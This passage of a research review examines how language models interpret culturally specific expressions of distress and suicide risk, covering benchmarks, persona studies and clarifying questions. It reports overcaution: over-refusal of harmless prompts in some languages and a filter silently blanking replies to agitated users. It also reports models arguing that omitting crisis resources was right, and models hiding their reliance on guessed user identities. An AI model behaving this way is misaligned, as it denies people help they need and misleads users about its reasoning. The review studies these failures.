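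The nearest multilingual evidence concerns how often models refuse harmless requests:

- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found more refusals of harmless prompts in Indian languages than in English in all 20 of its comparisons. In English, the models refused only 1.5% to 2.8% of these prompts.
- *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found no detectable difference when it switched harmless prompts that sound dangerous into Spanish or Chinese. It had only 50 such prompts, so it could have missed a modest difference.
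- *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that an Olmo model refused 44.8% of harmless prompts in Arabic and 10.2% in Chinese, while a Llama model refused 7.1% and 5.9%. After extra safety training in many languages, Llama's rates fell to 1.2% and zero.

False alarms can vary greatly by language, but how much depends on the model, and training can remove most of them. The causes may also differ by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text politely. Wrongful refusals seemed to come mostly from swear words in Spanish and from misreading the meaning in French. If the same is true of talk about death, models might need to react less to the word "die" in one language and to better understand the whole phrase in another.

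A refusal is different from mistaking a joke for a crisis. Real crises are rare, so even a low rate of such mistakes can account for many of a model's alarms. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by a company that employs several of them. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. An automated judge flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.8%, but five of its 11 flags were wrong.

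The study's labelling rules list "I could die of embarrassment" as an exaggeration. If unfamiliar exaggerations in another language increased a system's false-alarm rate to 5%, the system would raise about 30 false alarms for the same six real cases, and a person checking the flags might well stop taking them seriously.

In an extreme case of coded speech from the same company's records, a user had explained a private system of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in these symbols, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. It would have needed a memory of the user's earlier explanation, because knowledge of a language or culture would not have helped.

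### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

A model that recognises a wish to die still has to respond well. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reported on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. That research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which came out that October and tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply to each should contain.

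The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis and 70.3% of those for directing the user to help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it left out at least one of the resources or safety steps the clinicians asked for.

The usual failing in these incomplete replies was partial or generic guidance on finding help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that in 94.5% the model had suggested some way of reaching human help during the conversation. If the sample is typical, models that recognised a crisis offered no such help in about 2% of conversations (5.5% of the 35.3% with incomplete replies). In about 6%, the final reply offered none, sometimes because the model had mentioned it earlier.

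The models' standards for a good reply may also differ from the clinicians'. When the researchers showed a model its own reply beside one that met a criterion its own had missed, the model usually chose its own. In 39.4% of the cases about directing users to help, it generated an argument that leaving out the resource had been right.

One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. It did so in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A filter like this would be most likely to cut off people who express distress dramatically, while letting through those who calmly describe a suicide plan.

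A model can also withdraw more gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (July 2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 American clinicians and trainees play clients who disclosed one risk factor after another. The more they disclosed, the less likely the open model OLMo-2-32b was to invite them to keep talking. A user could take this as rejection and stop seeking help.

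All the DistressBench conversations are in English and the criteria assume American crisis services, so the benchmark can't show whether models are worse at referring people who write in other languages. Raihan and colleagues included suicidal thoughts in their six-language evaluation, but they tested only whether models recognised them. A model could recognise the danger in a Malian woman's *dusukasi* and still refer her to an American crisis line.

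### What each error costs the user

Missing a real wish to die can cost someone their life, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. How many depends on what the system does when it raises one. If M is the harm of failing to act when someone is in danger and F is the harm of acting needlessly, the system should act when the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M)

Suppose that missing a user in danger is 99 times as harmful as showing a crisis number to someone who doesn't need it. The system should show the number whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Now suppose the system would alert the user's family instead, and that a needless alert is 25 times as harmful as a needless crisis number. The threshold rises to about 20%. These ratios are invented, but they show why one threshold cannot suit every action or place.

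Needless escalation does more harm where suicide is considered shameful. *Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations* describes a four-factor model of how culture affects suicide. One factor is how acceptable a community finds suicide and how a person copes with shame. For an unmarried woman in a small community, a rumour that she is suicidal could affect her marriage prospects and her family's standing. Some countries still treat attempted suicide as a crime. A system that contacted the police there could expose a user to prosecution, and a user who knew this would have good reason to hide a real crisis.

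False alarms may also make later danger harder to detect. Members of the Chinese groups already used homophones and abbreviations instead of direct words. Someone who gets a crisis number each time they exaggerate may learn to avoid the word "die", even when they mean it.

Missing an indirect mention of suicide can do harm even if the person survives. Someone who finally says that they are only in the way, and gets advice about sleep, may conclude that nobody wants to hear the rest. Asking a question often does less harm than missing the risk or overreacting to an exaggeration. *From Formative Research to Cultural Adaptation* describes interviews about adapting a therapy for Arabic-speaking refugees in Germany. Six of the 11 interviewees advised therapists to start with an indirect question, such as whether the person had thought about not waking up in the morning, and only then to ask about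 suicidal thoughts and plans.

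## Does telling a model the user's culture improve its reading?

A model may have learned something about a culture but not use it until the prompt names that culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When the question mentioned Japan, it answered "green", the colour of most pumpkins sold there. Developers might hope for the same effect with distress, so that a model told that a user is Japanese would interpret their fatigue correctly.

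### Fourteen symptoms and six nationalities

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models associate bodily symptoms of depression with Asian patients. They told a model that it was, for example, a Japanese person with depression, and asked it to pick the symptoms it was experiencing from a list of five bodily symptoms, such as fatigue and disturbed sleep, and nine psychological ones. The Western personas were American, Canadian and Australian, and the Eastern ones were Japanese, Chinese and Indian.

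The model had to choose one, three or five symptoms, and half the prompts also told it to think carefully about its cultural background. The researchers ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o and on small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, all of which now have successors. They measured what they call cultural alignment:

A = P(somatic | Eastern) − P(somatic | Western)

Each term is the share of chosen symptoms that were somatic, averaged over three nationalities. If somatic symptoms made up 60% of the choices for Eastern personas and 40% for Western ones, A would be 0.20. Sakai and colleagues counted any value above zero as a match with the clinical pattern.

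In English, only 3 of the 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of choices matched the clinical pattern, and in all 3 the model chose a single symptom. GPT-4o matched it most clearly. When told to consider culture, it chose a somatic symptom 73% of the time for Eastern personas and 38% for Western ones. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 67%. GPT-4o evidently had some information about the pattern but used it only when the prompt told it to consider culture.

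The researchers then gave the Eastern personas their prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. Alignment rose in 15 of the 30 combinations. It rose in all six for DeepSeek, the only model with a statistically significant gain, and fell in all six for GPT-4o.

Even DeepSeek's gain is hard to interpret, because the Western personas still had English prompts. If DeepSeek picks bodily symptoms more often in Chinese regardless of persona, its alignment would rise without any knowledge of how Chinese patients differ from Americans. A Chinese prompt with an American persona would have tested this. Language and a stated culture are not interchangeable in other tasks either. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports that models give different relationship advice when they adopt a cultural persona than when they write in that culture's language.

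### The same symptoms for everyone

The models chose certain symptoms for nearly every persona. The table shows how often they chose some of the 14 symptoms, as a share of the maximum possible number of times.

| Symptom | English prompts | Local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness, low energy | 62% | 64% |
| Depressed mood | 59% | 60% |
| Loss of interest or motivation | 39% | 27% |
| Anger and irritability | 22% | 41% |
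| Disturbed sleep | 15% | 20% |
| Suicidal ideas | 0% | 6% |

This ranking explains why nationality made so little difference. A model that always picks tiredness, depressed mood and loss of interest when it can choose three symptoms will pick one somatic symptom in three whether the person is American or Japanese, so A is zero. Several models did almost exactly this, and they also chose much the same symptoms when the prompt gave no nationality.

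The ranking is understandable because it largely matches textbook accounts of depression. DSM-5 requires either depressed mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression, and the prompt already described the person as depressed. It is more troubling that the models almost never chose suicidal ideas. Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from choosing them.

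In a second task, a model received one symptom and chose which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. Only 4 of 40 English-language combinations matched the clinical pattern. Qwen assigned almost every symptom, bodily or psychological, to Canadians rather than Chinese people. When prompted to pay attention to cultural nuances, it assigned every symptom to Chinese people. The instruction changed which nationality Qwen chose but did not help it distinguish bodily from psychological symptoms.

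### What would a perfect score show?

A model could get the highest possible alignment score, 1, by choosing fatigue for every Asian and sadness for every Westerner. This would be a crude stereotype, far more extreme than the difference clinicians have found. A better measure would penalise a model for exaggerating the difference as well as for missing it.

Clinical studies also disagree about whether Chinese patients report depressed mood less often than Western patients. Sakai and colleagues cite one study that found Australian patients reported it more often than Chinese patients, and another that found Chinese patients reported it more often than Canadians. A model that learned a single rule about how Eastern and Western patients differ could not match both findings.

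More fundamentally, the test is about what a typical patient would report, whereas a chatbot usually has to work out what a symptom means for a user who has already named it. Group averages help much less with this. In Parker's figures, the main complaint was somatic for 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients and 13% of Australians. If a model predicted bodily complaints from every Malaysian Chinese patient and psychological complaints from every Australian, it would be wrong for 40 in 100 of the Malaysian Chinese patients, about three times the rate for Australians, even though the cultural information was meant to help it read the Malaysian Chinese patients better.

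The two percentages also don't give the probability that someone with a headache is depressed, because they describe people who already had the diagnosis. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the patients at a general clinic are depressed and that half of the other patients mention a bodily symptom first. With Parker's 60%, a patient who mentions a bodily symptom first has about a 12% chance of being depressed. With his 13%, the chance is about 3%. This fourfold difference makes the patient's background useful to know and would justify asking about mood. But the Malaysian Chinese patient is still probably not depressed, so a model that interpreted every headache as a sign of depression would usually be wrong.

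Models tend to portray a typical patient even when nobody mentions culture. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models filled in psychiatric questionnaires while playing patients of a stated severity. Their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. When their scores on a depression questionnaire were high, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, whereas many real people with the same totals had only some of them. A persona test therefore mostly shows how a model pictures the average patient, and is weak evidence of how it would respond to a Japanese user who is sad but sleeps well.

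Developers who use invented patients can at least avoid building the stereotype into them. The method in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) assigns each patient's cultural identity independently of the diagnosis and requires patients from the same culture to differ. But its reviewers may not have shared the patients' backgrounds, so they could have missed a portrayal that someone from the culture would find false.

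Changing only the nationality is not enough. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* changed the nationality and language of 12 patients written for an English-speaking setting, but kept their life histories and symptoms. A "Bangladeshi" patient made this way describes an American patient's troubles in Bengali.

### Adapting emotional support

In *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) gave models more than the user's nationality. Their dataset, CultureCare, contains 462 Reddit posts by people in distress from Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. They started with 9,160 posts and removed those that expressed no personal distress or were unrelated to the culture. Annotators from each culture then marked passages that expressed distress and passages that referred to cultural matters, such as a family's view of therapy.

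Three small open models replied to posts under five sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to answer as a Reddit user. The other four added an instruction to answer as someone from the writer's culture, guidelines from an inventory of cross-cultural counselling skills, the annotators' notes on the post, or all three. OpenAI's o3-mini then scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for cultural awareness.

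| Instructions | Aya-Expanse-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user only | 3.37 | 3.24 | 3.12 |
| Role from the writer's culture | 3.51 | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Counselling guidelines | 3.69 | 3.49 | 3.30 |
| Annotators' notes | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| All three | 4.16 | 3.77 | 3.53 |

Combining role-play, guidelines and notes worked best for every model. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that role-play alone is not enough, but their claim that it does worse than guidelines or notes doesn't hold for Llama. On emotional support, role-play left scores for empathy and helpfulness unchanged or slightly lower, whereas the guidelines and the notes raised them for all three models. On German posts, even the full combination barely changed the cultural scores of Llama and Qwen.

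Human judges broadly agreed with o3-mini about which instructions worked best. Two people from each culture compared the replies, and for cultural awareness they preferred those written with either the notes or the full combination in all 12 pairings of model and culture. Two psychologists who reviewed 200 replies agreed that 80% of the models' replies did not add to the writer's distress, compared with 28% of the top Reddit comments.

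In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), Faria, Moin and Mridha found a similar result with 625 real cases from Bangladesh. Replies from GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were closer to those of clinical psychologists when the models had a detailed prompt instead of a conventional one.

The CultureCare results are encouraging about replies but less informative about interpretation. The notes came from people who had already found the culturally important passages, which is much of what a chatbot would have to do itself. The researchers also chose posts in which culture mattered. The judge rewarded knowledge of the culture, so a reply that brought up culture when the user was upset about something else might score just as well.

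One of the paper's examples shows the risk. A 17-year-old from Sudan with anger problems says that stigma rules out therapy and wonders about taking up boxing. The culturally adapted reply tells him that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic and suggests talking to a trusted relative or friend. He had already clearly explained what kept him from therapy, so he didn't need a description of Arab men. The Reddit commenter encourages him to try boxing and asks whether he could find a discreet therapist.

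### People who keep some customs and not others

A model also can't tell from a user's nationality which of that culture's customs the user follows. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 users, ten from each of six cultures, each with a different mix of customs to follow or avoid. One Afghan user might defer to family elders about treatment, while another would rather decide alone. The models answered 52 health questions for each user, and the researchers checked whether the answers suited that user's preferences.

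GPT-5.2 accommodated 3.5% of the customs that users followed when it had no background information, 6.5% after it read earlier conversations that revealed their preferences, and 22.2% when the prompt listed the preferences outright. When users wanted to avoid a custom, it respected that preference much more often, 52% of the time after reading the conversations. But the rate was already 47% with no background information, so most of this success came from ignoring the customs by default.

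These percentages are rough, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and it agreed with human annotators only 62% to 64% of the time. But the difference between 6.5% and 22.2% suggests that a model does far better when it is told what a person wants than when it has to infer it. The list of preferences is also much more specific than "the user is Afghan", which would fit both the woman who defers to her elders and the one who doesn't.

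### When identity becomes the explanation

In *CompAIssionate Other* (November 2026), Goel, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when a user states an identity. They collected 1,307 English posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other distress, leaving out any that already mentioned the writer's ethnicity, religion, immigration status or similar traits. They then added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", and changed nothing else. Nine of the added identities were marginalised groups and four were majorities. The controls were "student", "teacher" and the original post.

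Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, replied to every version. Each model recognised suicide risk and provided crisis resources at nearly the same rates for marginalised and majority identities, with differences of less than two percentage points.

Their explanations of the distress changed more. Gemini attributed the writer's distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% of its replies to posts from a Reddit forum about suicide and 8.7% of those to posts from a self-harm dataset. For majority identities, the figures were 0.5% and 0.3%. The rate was highest for immigrants, whose distress Gemini linked to being an immigrant in 14% of replies on the first set and 34% on the second.

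One writer was worried about recovering from surgery, paying the rent and a difficult relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned financial worries. When the post began "I'm an immigrant", almost the same sentence mentioned the writer's immigration status instead. The reply was sympathetic, but it left out a problem the writer had described and added one that nothing in the post suggested. Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", a term other researchers had used for medical students' accounts of refugee patients.

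A listener's reasonable assumption that people mention being an immigrant for a reason, especially in the first sentence, can't fully explain why the models attributed distress to it. They attributed distress to being a student or a teacher in at most 1.4% of replies. Some of the attributions could also have been correct. The researchers checked whether the post supported each explanation, but they couldn't check whether it was true because they had added the identities themselves. Another model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the replies, and a researcher who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 49.

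Singling out immigrants in this way did not get them more specific help. Fewer than 3% of replies to them included a resource meant for their group, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

When the researchers replaced the general prompt with guidelines written in consultation with a clinician, attribution to identity fell to 0.3% of replies on the Reddit posts about suicide and 0.8% on the self-harm dataset. But the models also mentioned identity less overall, so an immigrant who really was afraid of deportation might get a reply that avoided the subject. Aquilina's Reddit study had a similar trade-off. Naming the writer's community reduced overestimates of distress but made the models miss more of it.

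### What the user says and what the model guesses

The main argument for using cultural information is that the same symptom or word can mean different things in different cultures. Ringing in the ears can be terrifying to someone who attributes it to *khyâl*, and "tension" can refer to suicidal despair in Dhaka. A model that ignored the user's background would be biased toward the meaning most common in its training text, which for many phrases is the English speaker's.

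However, the information has to be right, and a model often has to guess it. Location and language are poor guides. Most of the Chinese posts in CultureCare came from people in English-speaking countries who identified with Chinese culture, so a system that relied on location would have missed them. The annotators also rejected posts by people who lived in Germany but were not culturally German. If a bilingual woman writes to a chatbot in English because she learned to talk about feelings at an American university, but uses her grandmother's expression for a pain she can't otherwise describe, the model can't rely on either language alone to interpret what she writes.

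Models can also infer an identity that contradicts the one the user has stated. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave three small open models conversations about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that research associates with particular groups. The models inferred the user's gender and race from these stereotypes, and for some groups they did so even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. Gemma 2, for instance, inferred that a user was a woman after he discussed clothing design, although he had introduced himself as a man. The researchers could largely correct such errors by adjusting the models' internal activations toward the stated identity, but users can't do this.

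The type of clue also matters. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label to signal that an American user was Black or White. They measured how each clue changed the answers of GPT-5.2 and two small open models to questions about health, pay and the law. The same type of clue changed the answers in nearly the same way for Black and White users (an average correlation of 0.98), while different types of clue to the same race produced much less similar changes (0.66). Tests that state a user's culture may therefore be a poor guide to how a model answers when it has to infer the culture from a name.

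One way to use a guess without treating it as fact is to weight each interpretation by how likely it is. Suppose that a phrase about the heart implies a 40% chance of severe depression if the user belongs to a certain community and a 5% chance if not. If *p* is the probability that this user belongs to it, given everything the model has read, then:

P(severe depression) = 0.40*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

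With *p* = 0.3, the answer is about 16%. The estimate would be 40% if the model assumed membership from the user's surname, and 5% if it assumed she belonged to the majority culture. If the user then says that the phrase is her family's usual way of describing despair, the model no longer has to guess her community to interpret it.

Privacy is another reason to treat a model's guesses about users differently from what users state. Users may be hiding their religion, ethnicity or immigration status from people around them, and a reply that names it could expose them if someone else reads the screen. But a guess that the model doesn't mention is harder to correct. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which models relied on such guesses but did not disclose this when asked.

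Even accurate information about a user should influence some judgments more than others. Culture is good evidence of what an unfamiliar phrase might mean and what kind of help someone may be able to accept, but much weaker evidence of why this person is unhappy or how unhappy they are. In Wong's triage test, stating the same American location in every language made the advice differ more between languages, which is a reason for caution about using culture to decide what action to recommend. If a Mandarin speaker in Ohio says that her heart is tired, her language is a good reason to consider exhaustion as well as heart disease, but not to assume that she is ashamed of seeing a therapist or that moving to America wore her out.

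## What can a system do when it cannot be sure what a user means?

A chatbot that cannot tell what a phrase means can ask the user. The answer will usually be better evidence than a guess based on the user's language or nationality. But questions take time and patience, and someone in distress may leave instead of answering, so the system needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking.

### When a question is worth asking

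In the invented community described earlier, 30% of severely depressed users and 5% of the others use a certain phrase about the heart. A reader who knows this puts the probability of severe depression at 0.40 after hearing the phrase. As before, we assign a penalty of 4 to missing a severe case and 1 to recommending a doctor needlessly. We now add a penalty of 0.25 for asking a question, and assume that the answer always shows whether the user is severely depressed.

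Recommending a doctor straight away has an expected loss of 0.60, because there is a 60% chance that the advice is needless. Ignoring the phrase has an expected loss of 1.60 (0.40 × 4). Asking has a loss of 0.25, so the reader should ask. With these losses, asking is the best choice whenever the probability that the advice is needed is between about 0.06 and 0.75.

| Reader | Probability of severe depression | Expected cost of ignoring | Expected cost of recommending a doctor | Cost of asking | Best choice |
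|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the idiom | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Ask |
| Sure of the literal meaning | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Ignore |
| Unsure which meaning is right | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.25 | Ask |

The literal reader again estimates that 5% of severely depressed users and 10% of the others use the phrase. It calculates an expected loss of 0.21 from ignoring it, slightly less than the loss from asking a question, so it does not ask. The true expected loss from ignoring the phrase is 1.60.

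The reader in the last row gave the two meanings equal weight before hearing the phrase. Averaging the two sets of rates implies that 17.5% of severely depressed users and 7.5% of the others would use the phrase. A user who says it therefore has a 0.21 probability of being severely depressed, which is high enough for the reader to ask. This reader does as well as the one that started with the correct meaning of the idiom.

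The literal reader gave severe depression a 5% chance, but it treated one reading of the user's words as certain, so it never asked what the user meant. A model that reports only the probability of depression can look suitably cautious while treating a wrong translation as certain. Developers should therefore have a model list a phrase's possible meanings and the probability of each before it estimates severity.

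### The Cultural Formulation Interview

Clinicians already have a set of questions for finding out what a patient means, called the Cultural Formulation Interview. *Culture hidden in plain sight* describes the four areas it covers: how patients define the problem, what they think caused it and who supports them, how they have coped and sought help so far, and what help they want now. One question is how they would describe the problem to family, friends or others in their community. The answer could include an idiom that a patient would not use with a doctor.

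*A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome "El Salto"* (Barcelo, Blair and colleagues, 2025) describes an 87-year-old Cuban-American woman who had felt sad since learning that she had Parkinson's disease. She also mentioned *un salto*, "a jump", in her abdomen. The doctors asked about its cause, and she linked it to worry about her family. They also asked whether her background made a difference, and she said people in her community often spoke of a *salto* when describing how the body reacts to stress. She had felt it since her teens and thought it was normal, because her mother and grandmother had felt it too. The doctors diagnosed an anxiety disorder as well as depression.

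Her score on a standard questionnaire already indicated moderate anxiety, so the interview mainly helped to explain the *salto*. The doctors also considered diseases of the stomach, heart and nerves, and they had blood tests and a heart tracing to help them. A chatbot could ask the same questions, but it would still have to suggest a medical check because it can't run those tests.

Researchers tested a 14-question draft of the interview in 2011 and 2012 with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in six countries. Afterwards, both groups rated how practical, acceptable and useful it was on a scale from −2 to +2. Patients' average ratings were all about 1.3. Clinicians' averages were lower, from 0.75 for practicality to 0.98 for acceptability. The interview took 23 minutes on average, and clinicians were about four minutes faster the second time they used it. Some found it jumbled or too rigid, and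 some patients became upset by what it brought up. The trial did not test whether the interview made diagnoses more accurate.

The Swedish trial mentioned earlier did look at diagnoses. *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice* reports that 26.9% of the patients who had the interview still had no definite diagnosis at the end of the assessment, compared with 23.8% of the others. The researchers had expected the interview to lower that share, though the difference could easily be due to chance. More information about a patient can raise new possibilities as well as rule out old ones, so the question that settles everything for 0.25 is an idealisation.

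Clinicians also tend not to use the interview. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) describes a large Dutch mental health service that created an online course, trained coaches and added the questions to its intake form, but staff used the interview in only 13.2% of intakes. In Stockholm, Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues (2026) ended a trial with parents early because after 18 months they had recruited only 57 of the 248 participants they needed (*Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment*). A chatbot does not have other patients waiting, but according to *Identity under threat*, published in July 2026, nobody had yet evaluated the interview in a fully online service.

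The most useful questions for a chatbot's first reply are probably how the user would describe the problem to their family, what troubles them most about it and what they think is causing it. Barcelo and colleagues also suggest asking whether the patient has heard of others in their community experiencing something similar, which would help to distinguish a shared idiom from a personal expression. The question about background and identity helped with the *salto*, but it's riskier in a first reply because some models readily attribute an immigrant's distress to being an immigrant.

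A model could use the woman's own words and ask what it feels like when her heart is tired and what has been going on lately. That wording lets her describe palpitations, exhaustion or both. The model would then need to ask how severe her symptoms are.

### Do models ask?

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and immediately gets a long reply from ChatGPT. The user might be pregnant or have recently had surgery, and might not realise that this matters. The paper argues that most tests miss this danger because they begin with a clinical case that researchers have already organised.

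Missing information can make a model much less accurate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of multiple-choice medical cases. The model answered 58% to 69% correctly with limited information and 86% to 91% with full information. Good questions could therefore raise its accuracy by as much as 22 to 28 percentage points, depending on the set.

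Models differ greatly in how readily they ask for more information. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the facts about each of 50 invented patients, for a total of 200 situations. In each one, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed in 137 of the 200. With all the facts revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen still asked for more information in half the cases.

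Qwen's questions were not clearly better than random ones. It diagnosed correctly 43.8% of the time when given the fact it had asked for and 38.1% when given a random fact from those still hidden, a difference well within the margin of error. In the 81 cases where the two facts differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. Receiving the fact it had asked for did seem to make Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, right or wrong. The sample is small, and Qwen had to pick from a list, so it might do better or worse if it wrote its own questions.

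*MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reach the right diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In another 40%, it had gathered enough evidence but hedged or gave only general advice about tests. Models failed to ask the right questions much more often when the simulated patients described their symptoms vaguely. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) similarly reports that models often respond superficially to unclear answers and do not follow them up. These findings are worrying for people who use idioms a model doesn't know, since their descriptions are vague to the model.

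Telling models to ask more questions may not be enough. Yang and Wu cite an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which such an instruction made models' diagnoses worse. These tests also concern missing medical facts, such as whether a patient has a fever. A model that has confidently misread an unfamiliar expression of distress has no reason to ask what it means, and there seems to be no published test of whether models ask.

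### Questions and people in crisis

Someone who wants to die may feel interrogated by a string of questions, or think the chatbot is stalling, and close the window. In the invented example, suppose that some severely depressed users leave when the chatbot asks and get no help. At a probability of 0.40, each additional 10% of them who leave adds 0.16 to the expected loss from asking. If more than about 22% left, recommending a doctor at once would be better.

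A chatbot can avoid much of this risk by offering help and asking a follow-up question in the same message. Most chatbots already do this when the danger is explicit. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in English with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a plain statement such as "I have thought about killing myself". The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies and asked about the user's safety in 72.6%.

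The simulated user then refused the help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. The table shows how four of the chatbots responded to these refusals.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.6% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
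| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Across all 17 chatbots, only 2.0% of the replies that urged the user to seek help asked what might stop them. Asking matters a great deal across cultures, because a user may refuse a crisis line if no one there speaks their language, if they fear the police, or if a cousin works at the clinic. A chatbot that doesn't ask can only repeat its advice or drop it. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. Their scripted user also never explained a refusal, though a real person might.

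Asking a user what they meant can also be kinder than treating an ambiguous statement as a crisis. Stamatis and colleagues instructed their automated judge that wrongly flagging someone who isn't suicidal is jarring and distressing for that person. If a chatbot asks what someone meant by "I want to leave," they can explain that they were talking about their job. The Cultural Formulation Interview offers no direct evidence on such cases, because its field trial and the Swedish trial both excluded patients at acute risk of suicide. When a user has stated a plan, or the probability of danger is already high, a chatbot should give the advice first and ask only a few questions, all about safety.

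### Questionnaires built from local idioms

Developers can also put local knowledge into a system beforehand, so that it needs to ask users fewer questions. Psychiatric researchers have done something similar with questionnaires for decades. For the Shona Symptom Questionnaire, an early example from Zimbabwe, researchers interviewed local people about distress and wrote questions from the idioms they heard, instead of translating an American questionnaire.

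Cork and colleagues found that most such questionnaires in their review had moderate to high validity, meaning that their scores agreed reasonably well with other evidence of distress. One exception was a Haitian depression scale, which was acceptable at detecting people with depression but worse at ruling out those without it. Its developers could not fix the second problem without missing too many cases. Two of the 29 papers described treatments that drew on idioms, one for Korean women with hwabyung and one for Latina women with PTSD. Both treatments did better than the alternatives they were compared with, but it is unclear from either study whether the idioms were the reason.

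The translations are weaker. Of the 17 papers that explained how they translated idioms into English, 16 were unclear or inadequate on at least one of the reviewers' eight criteria. None reported several independent translations in both directions, and only four adequately described how translators settled disagreements. Many of the definitions that a language model could learn from English-language research therefore rest on translations that readers cannot check.

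If a user in Harare says she is thinking too much, a chatbot could follow up with the other items in a Shona questionnaire, which are better questions than any the model is likely to invent. The published figures also show how often people with and without a disorder agree with each item, which is close to the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. But a developer cannot simply apply these figures to a user's first message, because they describe people who answered a direct question. Far fewer would volunteer the same phrase, as the World Health Organization's study of depressed patients showed for sadness.

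### Training on Nigerian Pidgin

Another approach is *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* uses 432 recorded spoken answers from people aged 18 to 40. The prompts followed the nine items of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire; one asked about a time the person had slept well. Linguists, psychologists and native speakers scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how often the symptom occurred, noted whether its wording was literal or figurative, and explained any slang.

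The team fine-tuned three models on most of the answers and tested them on the rest. GPT-4.1 gave the right score 94.5% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 82.7% and the small Phi-3-mini 71.8%. GPT-4.1 also handled every answer about self-harm correctly.

These figures are much less reliable than they look, because the test set had only 42 answers and none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 42. If the answers were spread evenly over the nine items, about five concerned self-harm. The researchers did not report how the models did before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much the training helped. GPT-4.1 might have understood most of the answers without it. The models were also given the symptom each answer was about, whereas a chatbot has to work that out.

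The labels could also make a model too certain. Annotators recorded "my head just dey heavy" as an expression of low energy or mental fatigue, which may well have been right for the person who said it. But a model that has learned this as the meaning of the phrase is as certain of the figurative meaning as the reader in the invented example is of the literal one, and it may not ask about a headache. If several annotators had each recorded what else the phrase could mean, a model trained on the same recordings could have learned to be unsure.

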